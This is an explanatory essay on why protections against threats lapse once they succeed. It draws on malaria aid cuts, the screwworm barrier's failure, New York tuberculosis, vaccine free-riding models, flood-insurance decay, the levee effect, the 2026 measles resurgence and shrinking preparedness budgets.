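In 2025 donors quickly made a much larger cut. The US government ended 86 percent of USAID's programs, and Britain, France, Germany and others also announced aid cuts. Osoro and Hill (2025), in *African leaders and regional institutions*, report that malaria services were disrupted in more than half of Africa's malaria-endemic countries. Forty percent of planned campaigns to distribute bed nets ran late. National malaria surveys also stalled in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, which made it harder to measure the damage as it happened.

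Malaria still caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to Chestnutt, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritising in a crisis*, so complacency after success does not explain these cuts. The people who cut the money did not live where the disease was. Even before the cuts, cases in Ethiopia had already climbed from under one million in 2019 to over 10 million in 2024, and Chestnutt and colleagues point to conflict, climate and resistance as well as money. The US has since restored some funding at a lower level. Neither paper has case counts from after the cuts, so how much malaria the cuts have caused is still unknown.

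### How the screwworm came back

A defense can also fail while people are still running it, as happened with the New World screwworm. This fly lays its eggs in the open wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its maggots eat the living flesh. Untreated animals usually die. A US survey in 1935 found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone, according to Construction Physics' *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*. Ranchers who didn't check their animals at least every two days could expect to lose some.

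The defense relies on female screwworms mating only once. Factories breed flies by the million and sterilize them with radiation, and planes drop them over infested country. A female that mates with a sterile male has no living offspring. The method suits screwworms because there are only around 100 wild ones per square mile, and factory flies can vastly outnumber them.

The number of sterile flies a program needs to release depends on how well the factory males compete for mates. Suppose a wild population would grow fivefold each generation without control, and a sterile male is half as likely as a wild one to win a mate. With S sterile males for each wild male, a fraction 1/(1 + 0.5S) of the females find a fertile mate, and the population multiplies by 5/(1 + 0.5S). It shrinks only if S is above 8. If generations of factory breeding make the sterile males only a quarter as likely as wild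 ones to win a mate, S has to be above 16. The numbers are invented, but a real program could lose control in the same way while dropping as many flies as ever.

The US declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966, but large outbreaks continued through the 1970s, with 95,000 cases in 1972 according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The country was not really free of the fly until about 1980. The eradication program then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and by 2006 it had cleared all of Panama except Darién, the jungle province on the Colombian border. There COPEG, a joint US-Panama organization, dropped sterile flies every week to keep out screwworms from South America.

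Maintaining a short barrier takes far fewer sterile flies than clearing a continent. COPEG was making about 20 million a week in early 2023, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026), compared with 500 million a week in the 1960s campaign. The lower output made the barrier cheap to run but left little in reserve. A second plant, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, had closed in 2012. Joseph Annelli, a former emergency programs director at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told FactCheck.org for *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) that several governments had come to think the spare capacity was no longer necessary.

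Screwworm cases in Panama rose in 2022, and in late February 2023 officials in Darién faced about 800. In April COPEG decided to raise production to 100 million sterile flies a week. The plant reached that target 19 months later, in November 2024, but by then it was too low. The screwworm had crossed Costa Rica and Nicaragua in the meantime, and Mexico confirmed its first case that same month. Mexico has since confirmed about 51,000 cases. The US closed its border to Mexican cattle for more than 15 months from May 2025, which at best slowed the fly's advance.

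On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed the outbreak's first US case, in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas (APHIS, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*). The response seemed to be working in August and September, which had four and three new infestations, but Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M University, thinks the summer was just too hot and dry for the fly (Marfa Public Radio, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, 2026). There were 36 cases in October and 104 in November. By 29 November the total was 191, spread over Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (KEDT, *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge*, 2026).

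Officials are now rationing sterile flies. When the USDA shifted releases from South Texas toward Arizona and New Mexico, more cases turned up in South Texas. Reuters put the combined output of the plants in Panama and Mexico at about 150 million flies a week in early November, and Marfa Public Radio put it at about 200 million at the end of the month. A Texas plant, estimated to cost $600 million, should add 300 million a week when it is fully running. In July the USDA expected the plant's first flies around November 2027. By August it had moved the opening up to spring 2027, according to *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open* (Douglas, 2026). FOX 26 Houston later reported, in *USDA begins hiring for new Texas fly-breeding facility*, that construction would end in April 2027 and the plant would open in the middle of the year.

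If all three plants reach full capacity, they will make 500 million flies a week, the same as in the 1960s. Paul Kaiser, a retired geneticist who helped run two screwworm plants, expects it to take several years to clear Texas and more than a decade to push the fly back to Darién. Arizona's state veterinarian said in KJZZ's *As New World screwworm spreads, Arizona's weather is playing a role* (2026) that two or three days in the 40s Fahrenheit, day and night, could kill many of the flies there. But if the fly reaches Florida or California this winter, the climate will suit it.

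### Why the barrier failed

Nobody knows for certain why the screwworm barrier failed. The favorite explanation among the entomologists in *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* is that the factory flies had deteriorated. By 2022 COPEG had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, and entomologists said it should have changed strains at least every eight years, or even every two or three. David Taylor, a retired entomologist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, calls the deterioration only a suspicion, but Kaiser says the flies obviously could not compete with wild males. In 2023 COPEG's then director told a Panamanian newspaper that the fly "wasn't being effective enough". The plant has no direct test of how well its males perform in the wild, so a decline could go unnoticed. COPEG had a replacement strain in production by March 2023, and the outbreak continued, but the old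 strain may still have been the cause, because by then there were too many wild flies for the plant to overwhelm.

Cattle movement explains the speed of the fly's advance better than it explains why the advance began. Cartels move cattle north illegally with false veterinary papers, and their routes match the fly's path. Yet smugglers had brought infested animals from Colombia into Darién every year while the barrier held. The experts found no good evidence for some Republicans' claim that migrants carried the fly north in any numbers. A growing cattle herd in Darién and rising infestation across the border in Colombia may have put more pressure on the barrier. Maxwell Scott, an entomologist at North Carolina State University, expects the answer to be a mix of causes and thinks people may never know it.

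Monitoring was slow. Panama declared an emergency only in July 2023, about five months after the 800 cases in Darién. Kaiser argues that the officials in charge should have seen the problem in 2022, restricted animal movement and collected a new strain at once. He calls the breach "completely avoidable". Better monitoring later would have helped less. Taylor thinks that once the screwworm reached Nicaragua, the shortage of flies made its arrival in the US inevitable.

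The Trump administration's cuts, which many Democrats blame, did not cause the breach, because the screwworm was already in Mexico when the cuts came in 2025. The USDA's inspection service lost about 2,000 people, 23 percent of its staff, and the administration canceled some projects that monitored the fly in Central America. The cuts may have hampered the response, and three former officials have said so, but nobody has published how many of the lost staff worked on screwworm. Longer-running cuts to the government's veterinary workforce, under both parties, fit the dates better, though they are hard to connect to the events in Darién.

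The lack of reserve capacity is the best-documented failure. It explains why a few hundred cases in one province became an outbreak across a continent, though not the breach itself. The program had kept up the weekly flights, which people could see, and neglected things that mattered only if something went wrong. COPEG also decided not to use an all-male strain that Scott field-tested in 2018. Such a strain would make the system more efficient, because sterile females are useless and may distract the sterile males.

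### Tuberculosis in New York

New York City's tuberculosis epidemic shows that a lapse can leave a threat more dangerous than it was before. Tuberculosis had been declining in the city for most of the century. In 1972 the federal government ended its grants specifically for tuberculosis control, and during the fiscal crisis of the 1970s the city cut its own services. A cure took at least six months of drugs, and most patients felt better long before then, so the clinics' main job was to make sure people finished the course. Patients who stop early can fall ill again and infect others, sometimes with bacteria that have become drug-resistant.

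Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent Tuberculosis in New York City*, followed patients admitted to Harlem Hospital in 1988. Of the 178 whom the hospital discharged on treatment, it lost track of 89 percent before they finished. From 1978 to 1992 the number of cases in the city nearly tripled, reaching 3,811, and the share of patients with drug-resistant bacteria more than doubled. HIV, which makes people far more likely to develop tuberculosis, arrived in the same years, and homelessness and crowded shelters helped the disease spread. Brudney and Dobkin blamed all of these along with the cuts.

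The recovery suggests that the cuts mattered a good deal, because the city reversed the epidemic while HIV and homelessness were still widespread. It hired workers to watch patients swallow their pills, in clinics, at home or on the street, and hospitals improved their isolation of infectious patients. Cases fell by 21 percent in two years, to 2,995 in 1994. Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues (1995), in *Tuberculosis in New York City*, attributed the decline mainly to a larger share of patients completing treatment. A commonly cited estimate puts the cost of the epidemic and of regaining control at more than $1 billion. Nobody can say exactly how much of that the old clinics would have saved, since HIV would have raised cases anyway.

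## Why do people stop protecting themselves when protection works?

Officials and donors caused most of the lapses in malaria control, but the New York tuberculosis patients who stopped taking their pills once they felt well made that decision themselves. Many defenses depend on such private decisions. Parents have to get their children vaccinated, homeowners have to renew their flood insurance, and in Buterin's 2042 scenario people have to put on masks when their testers beep. Some people stop because it makes sense for them, though it is bad for everyone else, and others stop because they have forgotten a danger that is as large as ever.

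### The selfish case for skipping a vaccine

Suppose a mother thinks catching measles would be ten times as bad for her child as the burden of vaccination, which includes a morning off work, a sore arm and her fear of side effects. If she cares only about her own child, the vaccine is worth it when an unvaccinated child has more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever catching measles. Before there was a vaccine, nearly every child caught it, so vaccination would clearly have been worth it. Once most other children are immune, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. She then has a selfish reason to skip the vaccine, although the virus is as dangerous as before and would spread again if enough parents did the same.

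People want less protection as a disease becomes less common, which economists call prevalence-dependent demand. Geoffard and Philipson argued in *Disease Eradication* (1995, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997) that private demand therefore cannot eradicate a disease. Each vaccination reduces the next person's benefit from getting one. If everyone else has had a perfect vaccine, the last person gains nothing from it and won't buy it at any price. Giving the vaccine away doesn't fully solve the problem, because the visit still takes time and some parents worry about side effects.

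The argument is weaker when a disease is already spreading as the vaccine arrives. People may then want a dose even if everyone else is getting one, because they could catch the disease from someone already infected. The argument applies best to children born after the disease has become rare.

In the model in *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004), parents compare r, the perceived harm of vaccination divided by the perceived harm of infection, with π, the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease. For the mother above, r is 0.1. Parents vaccinate when π is above r and refuse when it is below, so coverage settles where the two are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no parent can do better by changing only her own choice.

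To find π, suppose the disease is always present at a steady level and the vaccine is perfect. The susceptible share then stays at the outbreak threshold, 1/R0. If the death rate is the same at every age, susceptible people also account for 1/R0 of all deaths. When vaccination coverage is p, a share 1 − p of newborns joins the susceptible group. Births equal deaths, so out of every 1 − p who join, 1/R0 die of something else without ever catching the disease. The rest catch it:

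π = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − p))

For an R0 of 15, the formula gives these risks.

| Vaccination coverage | Chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 92% | 17% |
| 93.3% or more | 0% |

As vaccination coverage rises, the risk of infection falls slowly at first and then very quickly. Parents therefore keep a strong reason to vaccinate until coverage is close to the herd immunity threshold, and lose it over the last few percentage points. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* builds the same pattern of risk into its experiment on vaccination choices.

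Setting π equal to r and solving for coverage gives the equilibrium:

P* = 1 − 1/(R0 × (1 − r))

If r is 0.1, coverage settles at 92.6 percent, less than one point below the 93.3 percent that would end transmission. Out of every million newborns, 74,000 go unvaccinated and 7,400 of them catch the disease. If r is 0.5, coverage settles at 86.7 percent. If r is above 0.93, nobody vaccinates, because even in a wholly unvaccinated population the risk from the disease would be too small to justify the vaccine. For any r above zero, coverage settles below the threshold, so parents who see any drawback to the vaccine will never eliminate the disease by acting only in their own interest.

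Bauch and Earn also concluded that a vaccine scare tends to reduce coverage more when the disease is more contagious, since coverage was higher to begin with. They concluded too that it is harder to win parents back than it was to lose them, even if their fear of the vaccine fades a great deal.

The free-riding equilibrium takes time to appear. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* models successive groups of children born after a vaccine becomes available. The disease is still common when the first group is born, so their parents vaccinate fully. Parents of the next group may do the same, though their children's risk is already somewhat lower. Eventually, parents do better by relying on the immunity of older children than by vaccinating, but an outbreak could still reach their children if later parents skip the vaccine too. These years of low disease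 resemble the honeymoon period after mass vaccination, except that coverage falls.

People may give up on a weak defense, such as a partly effective vaccine, at the height of an epidemic as well as after it. In *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, a person vaccinates when the harm of infection, multiplied by the reduction in risk from the vaccine, exceeds the burden of vaccination. That reduction is small when infection is rare, and also when infection is so common that vaccinated people would probably catch the disease anyway.

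These models assume that parents are selfish, well informed and alike. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a 2026 review, adds a term for altruism and concludes that trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation also shape what people do. The models are useful mainly for showing that demand can fall without anyone misjudging their own risk.

### Forgetting floods

Flood insurance is a better test than vaccination of whether people misjudge danger. If a homeowner drops her policy after ten dry years, herd immunity can't be the reason, because her neighbors' policies don't protect her. The dry years also don't make the river less likely to flood.

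*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compared large regional floods across the United States with the number of households holding flood insurance. Take-up jumped the year after a flood and then fell steadily to its previous level. It rose at a third of the rate in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones, apparently because news coverage alone led some households to buy insurance.

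Gallagher finds that people behave as if they estimate flood risk from experience but give little weight to the distant past. Suppose a river floods once a century on average and a homeowner remembers only the last ten years. After a flood, she puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10, which is ten times too high. If ten years then pass without another flood, she puts it at zero. About 90 percent of ten-year periods contain no such flood, so she will think the river harmless most of the time.

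Some of this may be turnover rather than forgetting, because people who move in after a flood never saw it. Gallagher's (2014) data fit either explanation. A simple lack of information was not the cause, though. Gallagher points out that homeowners had detailed flood-risk maps and still seemed less able to draw on floods from many years ago.

*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) reports the same quick fade in Georgia between 1978 and 2010. It also reports that demand responded only weakly to price, so cheaper premiums might do little to keep people insured.

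Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program*, studied how long households kept new flood insurance policies from 2001 to 2009. The median was between two and four years and hardly differed between high-risk and low-risk areas, while Americans typically stayed in a home for about seven years. People who had made small claims kept their insurance longer, but people who had made large ones dropped it sooner. It is hard to explain the early cancellations after large claims by forgetting. These people may have moved away or thought another disaster so soon was unlikely.

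Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. Seven extreme floods struck in that time. For about a generation after each one, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again. The researchers conclude that communities remember a flood for as long as there are living witnesses. Later settlers may also have had less choice of land, but that alone wouldn't explain why the same pattern followed several floods.

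One inexpensive remedy is to describe the risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* tested this approach in experiments with real money at stake. People shown the longer period bought more protection, even after seeing many rounds pass without a loss. Laboratory rounds take minutes, however, so the results may not show whether the effect would last for the decades a homeowner needs protection.

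### The levee effect

Protection can also encourage people to move into dangerous places. A levee stops small floods, so the land behind it looks safe. People build houses there, and fewer of them raise their floors or buy insurance. A flood large enough to top the levee then does far more damage than it would have done before the levee was built. Researchers now call this the levee effect. The American geographer Gilbert White made the problem famous, and his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, argued against relying on engineering alone.

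A levee that cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 reduces the expected damage tenfold, if nothing else changes. If a flood would destroy $100 million of property, the average loss falls from $5 million a year to $500,000. If the levee then attracts enough building to raise the property at risk to $1 billion, the average loss returns to $5 million a year. But that loss now comes as $1 billion of damage once every 200 years on average, so almost nobody living there will have seen it happen.

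When the US Army Corps of Engineers justified new hurricane defenses for New Orleans after a 1965 storm, it attributed 79 percent of the expected benefits to new development that the defenses would make possible (Burby 2006, *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*). Much of the newly developed land flooded in 2005. It is hard to measure how much development levees cause in general, because governments tend to build them where towns are already growing. The extra development may also be worth the risk, if people understand that risk.

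The levee effect makes a lapse more harmful in any well-defended world. If software seems secure, for instance, hospitals and power companies will connect more of their equipment to the internet. The damage a serious attack could do then grows during the quiet years, even if upkeep never slips.

### Measles in late 2026

Measles is the largest current example of a once-controlled disease coming back in rich countries. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026), the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, announced on 17 November 2026 that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. A country loses this status when the same strain circulates there for 12 months or more. The US had held it since 2000.

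The CDC (2026), the US public health agency, recorded 13 measles cases in 2020, 59 in 2023, 285 in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. By 3 December 2026 it had confirmed 6,943 for the year, according to *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026). In the latest breakdown, 96 percent of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. The CDC lists 12 deaths this year, and state health departments count at least 15. Both counts are still far below the 400 to 500 Americans measles killed each year before vaccination.

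Canada lost its measles elimination status first, when PAHO (2025) withdrew it in November 2025 after an outbreak that began in October 2024. Canada had 5,462 confirmed cases in 2025 and another 1,107 by mid-July 2026 (PAHO, 2026). The government declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026 (The Rio Times, *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status*, 2026), but Canada needs 12 months without transmission before it can regain the status.

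Vaccination had slipped before the US outbreaks began. CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) puts coverage with the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine at 92.4 percent for the 2025–26 school year, down from 95.2 percent in 2019–20. All but 11 states are now below 95 percent, the usual target for herd immunity, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026).

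A 2.8-point fall in the national average vaccination rate can't by itself explain an epidemic within six years, because the number of susceptible children grows slowly. Clusters of low vaccination matter more. The North American outbreaks started in close-knit Mennonite communities and then spread to other places with low vaccination rates, according to Gulf News' *Measles is no longer considered 'eliminated' in the US and Mexico*.

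### Was rarity the cause?

Americans kept vaccinating long after measles became rare, which the selfish model can't easily explain. After 2000 the country usually had fewer than 200 cases a year. If three million people were unprotected, probably an underestimate, 200 cases would give each of them a 1 in 15,000 chance of catching measles that year, or roughly 1 in 200 over a lifetime. A selfish parent who thought vaccination even 1 percent as bad as measles would have skipped it. Yet two decades after elimination, about 95 percent of children starting school had their shots. Some parents may have expected measles to return, but many were probably following their doctor's advice, the school's rules or other parents' example.

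Coverage of other vaccines is also evidence that the rarity of a disease did not drive the decline. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, kindergarten coverage fell by 2.8 percentage points for measles, 2.6 for polio and 2.9 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Wild polio stopped spreading in the US in 1979, while whooping cough sickened tens of thousands of Americans in 2024. If rarity drove the decline, more parents should have skipped the polio vaccine than the whooping cough vaccine. Coverage of all three fell by almost the same amount, which suggests a shared cause such as distrust, pandemic disruption or looser enforcement. However, children often get these vaccines at the same visits, so parents may not decide on each one separately.

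The response to outbreaks fits the prevalence account better. In New Mexico, uptake of the measles vaccine rose 55 percent during a 99-case outbreak in 2025 (CIDRAP, *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak*, 2026). Alberta's government said that vaccinations were running 50 percent above the previous year's level during its outbreak (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*, 2025). Health officials also ran campaigns in both places, so fear of measles may not explain all of the increase. Across the United States, exemptions from school vaccine rules rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent of kindergartners in 2025–26, during the worst measles outbreaks in decades. But most parents still lived far from any outbreak, and their children's risk had barely changed.

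Distrust of vaccines and the rarity of disease probably combine to reduce vaccination. In the formula, misinformation raises r, the perceived harm of the vaccine relative to the disease. If nearly every unvaccinated child catches measles, parents will refuse the vaccine only if a rumor convinces them that it is almost as bad as measles, but if almost no one catches it, a vague worry is enough. Rarity may therefore do little harm for decades while leaving a population easy to frighten. That would explain why coverage held up for so long, though it would also make the theory hard to disprove.

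Refusal doesn't explain all of the gap either. About 280,000 American kindergartners lacked proof of full measles vaccination in 2025–26, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, which leaves at least 125,000 without one. Some of these children may have been vaccinated but lacked the paperwork, and others may have missed appointments. In Canada, 92 percent of people had received a first dose but only 79 percent a second, according to World Health Organization figures in Global News' *Measles-free status in jeopardy in the Americas as outbreaks continue* (2025). Parents who accepted the first dose probably don't object strongly to the second, so missed appointments, poor access or a lack of urgency seem better explanations. Dawn Bowdish, an immunologist at McMaster University, said in CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* that the vast majority of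 Canadian parents still support childhood vaccination. She blamed the pandemic's disruption of health care, false information and loose exemption rules in some provinces.

School vaccine rules give parents a reason to vaccinate even when there is no disease. Five states allow exemptions only for medical reasons. In 2024–25, four of them (California, Connecticut, Maine and New York) were among the ten states with at least 95 percent coverage, according to KTVZ, and there was no figure for the fifth, West Virginia. Strict rules aren't the only way to reach that level, since the other six states did so with looser ones. Mississippi offers a better comparison because its rules changed. After a federal court opened the way to religious exemptions in 2023, exemptions jumped at once and coverage fell by about one percentage point. Measles was no rarer there than before, but skipping the vaccine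 had become easier.

School vaccination rules can depend on how recently people have seen the disease. California ended non-medical exemptions in 2015, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, and New York did so in 2019, during its own outbreak.

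## What happens to preparedness budgets after a crisis fades?

School rules can keep parents vaccinating their children when nobody has seen measles for years, but few rules make a legislature keep paying for laboratories and masks. Public health officials often call the result "panic and neglect," meaning that preparedness spending jumps in a crisis and falls afterward. The phrase fits some budgets much better than others, and it covers several reasons for the fall, not all of which involve forgetting.

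### American preparedness money since the anthrax letters

The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters sent to American news offices and senators in autumn 2001, which killed five people, led to two federal programs that still exist. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness program (PHEP) funds laboratories, disease tracking and emergency planning at 62 state, city and territorial health departments, and pays all or part of the wages of nearly 6,000 people. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) supports local groups of hospitals and emergency services that plan together and share supplies. *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (McKillop and Lieberman, 2024) describes how one of these groups found new places for the residents of a wrecked nursing home within hours when 18 tornadoes struck Oklahoma in April 2023.

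The table shows funding for both programs in millions of dollars. The 2002 and 2016 figures come from Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The 2013 figures come from HHS, the federal health department, and the 2014 figures from DoveMed's *HHS grants bolster health care and public health disaster preparedness*. The hospital figure for 2003 and both figures for 2024 come from McKillop and Lieberman, and the latest budget comes from *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). The conversion to 2024 dollars uses consumer prices and assumes 3 percent annual inflation after 2024.

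| Fiscal year | PHEP | PHEP in 2024 dollars | HPP | HPP in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (PHEP), 2003 (HPP) | 940 | 1,640 | 515 | 880 |
| 2013 | 584 | 790 | 332 | 450 |
| 2014 | 612 | 810 | 229 | 300 |
| 2016 | 651 | 850 | 255 | 330 |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 | 305 | 305 |
| 2026 | 735 | 690 | 307 | 290 |

Since the peak, the health departments' funding has lost about 58 percent of its value and the hospitals' funding about two-thirds. The exact numbers depend on which budget lines are counted, and some figures are awards while others are whole budget lines. Of the $307 million for hospitals in 2026, for example, only $240 million is going out in this year's awards (HealthcareNOW Radio's *ASPR Hospital Preparedness Program Continuation Guidance*, 2026). A wider count shows a similar decline, with preparedness funding at $862 million in 2022, about half the 2002 level after inflation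 (PR Newswire's *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health*).

Preparedness budgets jumped after the anthrax attacks, sank for about a decade and have changed little since. Later emergencies hardly show up in them because Congress paid for those separately. With only one peak, the budgets don't fit a repeating cycle of panic and neglect, which would produce several.

In 2009 the U.S. Congress approved more than $7 billion to fight H1N1 influenza, and health departments received about $1.4 billion of it. Four years later, their regular Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) awards were worth less than half their 2002 value.

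HHS announced its yearly preparedness awards on 1 July 2014, when the West African Ebola epidemic was already under way. They totaled $76 million less than the year before, and the hospital program took the biggest cut, 31 percent, according to Relias Media's *Federal funding drops for hospital disaster preparedness*. At the end of September, a Dallas hospital diagnosed the first US Ebola case in a man it had earlier sent home, and two of its nurses caught the virus. Nobody has shown that the cut caused these mistakes. In December, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money.

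Covid funding followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In fiscal 2020 ASPR, the agency that runs the hospital program, distributed $526 million in emergency money on top of the program's regular $248.5 million. That regular amount was worth about $300 million in 2024 dollars, almost exactly what the program received in 2024, so the pandemic left the hospitals' regular budget where it had been. The health departments' regular budget was worth less in 2024 than in 2016.

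### Masks and ventilators that nobody replaced

A stockpile needs continued spending, although it looks like a built-in defense because it is bought only once. The elastic on masks perishes, batteries die and someone has to pay rent on the warehouse.

In 2006, after bird flu had spread through Asia, California spent more than $200 million on a stockpile of three 200-bed mobile hospitals, 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. In 2011, facing a large deficit, the state stopped paying to maintain it, which saved at most $5.8 million a year, or about 3 percent of the purchase price. The masks expired, and the state gave the ventilators to local hospitals and agencies. In 2020, it was competing with buyers around the world for masks. Giving away the ventilators mattered less, since California had enough that April to lend 500 to other states.

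SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, nearly all of them around Toronto, and hospital workers were among the dead. Ontario then stored about 55 million N95 masks. By 2017 its auditor general found that more than 80 percent of the emergency supplies had expired, and officials were destroying them without buying replacements. When Covid arrived, the province had to ration masks in its hospitals and nursing homes.

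Buying supplies is a visible response to an outbreak, but replacing them as they expire is a yearly expense with no visible result. If masks last five years, a stock of 55 million needs 11 million new ones every year, which costs $5.5 million at 50 cents each. Hospitals could replace masks at no extra cost by using the oldest ones and refilling the warehouse, but the largest stock that rotation can keep fresh is yearly use multiplied by shelf life. If the hospitals use 2 million masks a year in normal times, rotation supports a stock of 10 million. Someone has to buy the other 45 million and throw them away unused every five years, which an auditor might well call waste.

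### Health aid and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

Health aid to poorer countries rose much higher than American preparedness budgets did, and then fell much further. Euronews (2025), citing the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, reported that it reached a record $80.3 billion in 2021 and was $38.4 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2009. Much of the 2021 money was for Covid and was bound to end, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because aid fell well below its 2019 level.

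Aid for health is probably still falling. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) forecasts that total aid from the main donor countries will drop another 6.9 percent this year. Health is taking the deepest cuts, and direct donor aid for it is heading for its lowest level in almost two decades.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026) concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was ten years ago. WHO and the World Bank set up the Board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to monitor preparedness. It thinks that new initiatives have improved some parts of preparedness, but that political division, ecological damage and travel are raising the risk faster than these improvements reduce it. Governments also made promises in the United Nations' 2023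 declaration on pandemics, which the Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) described as important words without enough material progress.

WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo an international emergency the day before the Board published its findings. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, writes in *Panic, Neglect, Repeat* (2026) that the outbreak involved Bundibugyo, a rare species of the virus that existing tests failed to detect, so it spread unnoticed for some time. By 24 May it had probably caused more than 1,000 cases and more than 100 deaths. There was no vaccine or specific treatment, and Dzau says disarray in global health funding hampered the response.

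Only the last of these problems is clearly a lost capability. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in 2007, but no vaccine against it had ever been licensed. Other defenses from earlier crises had survived. After 2014, governments and donors set up the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an emergency fund at WHO, and CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccine development. CEPI was among those looking for a candidate vaccine within days. But the United States had left WHO and closed USAID. People at the World Health Assembly in Geneva repeatedly told Dzau that the world is less prepared for a biological threat than in 2020. They know the field well, though many of them also work for organizations that have just lost funding.

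### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they added up the federal disaster money received in the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control works. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either than usual, after allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous result there and the national trend.

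Voters rewarded relief. They gave no detectable reward for preparedness, and they didn't reward their governors for it either.

Healy and Malhotra also compared damage in counties that had spent more and less on preparedness in earlier years. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, while damage averaged $16.5 billion. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar in the late 1980s to 5 cents by 2004.

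They suggest several reasons for the voters' behavior. Relief often arrives as a check to an individual, while a flood wall's benefits are shared across the county. Television covers rescues more than drainage work. A flood wall may not stop a flood until after the president who funded it has left office. And nobody can see the damage the wall prevented, just as a successful defense makes the threat look small.

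The $15 figure comes from a period when preparedness spending was tiny, so the money may have gone to the best projects, and a program ten times the size would probably return less per dollar. The evidence also comes from old elections and covers storms, floods and earthquakes, not epidemics. A president who prepares for an epidemic protects the whole country, so voters in any one county have even less reason to reward him.

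Disasters may not teach voters to value preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that found people oppose such spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster. This is a little surprising, since experience of floods did raise demand for flood insurance for a few years. Perhaps a flood leads people to protect their own homes without changing their views on federal budgets.

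### Money that was always going to run out

Some of the drop in funding after a crisis is planned, though it can look like neglect. Congress usually pays for emergencies with one-time appropriations that have an end date and a narrow purpose. When mpox and Covid were both spreading in the United States in 2022, health departments could not easily use their Covid money for mpox vaccination clinics.

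The CDC's program for reading the genes of dangerous microbes received more than $1.7 billion in 2021, on top of a regular budget of $40 million a year. The United States also spent over $500 million on a network that looks for viruses in wastewater. For 2025 the White House proposed $20 million to keep a smaller version running. Monitoring of this kind gives early warning in Buterin's imagined 2042, and the country built it in about three years without deciding who would pay for it afterwards. Congress also took back about $13.2 billion in unspent Covid money under a 2023 deal to raise the debt limit.

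Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) argues that temporary money can't sustain a trained workforce. That seems right, since few experienced people will stay in a job that ends when the grant does. McKillop and Lieberman wrote their analysis for the group, which campaigns for public health funding, so its judgment of how much is enough deserves some caution. It wants $1 billion a year for PHEP, well above today's $735 million but only about 60 percent of the 2002 budget after adjusting for inflation, so even the program's strongest supporters aren't asking for a return to the peak. Part of the early money presumably went to equipping laboratories and writing the first plans, which cost less to maintain than to create. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what upkeep alone requires.

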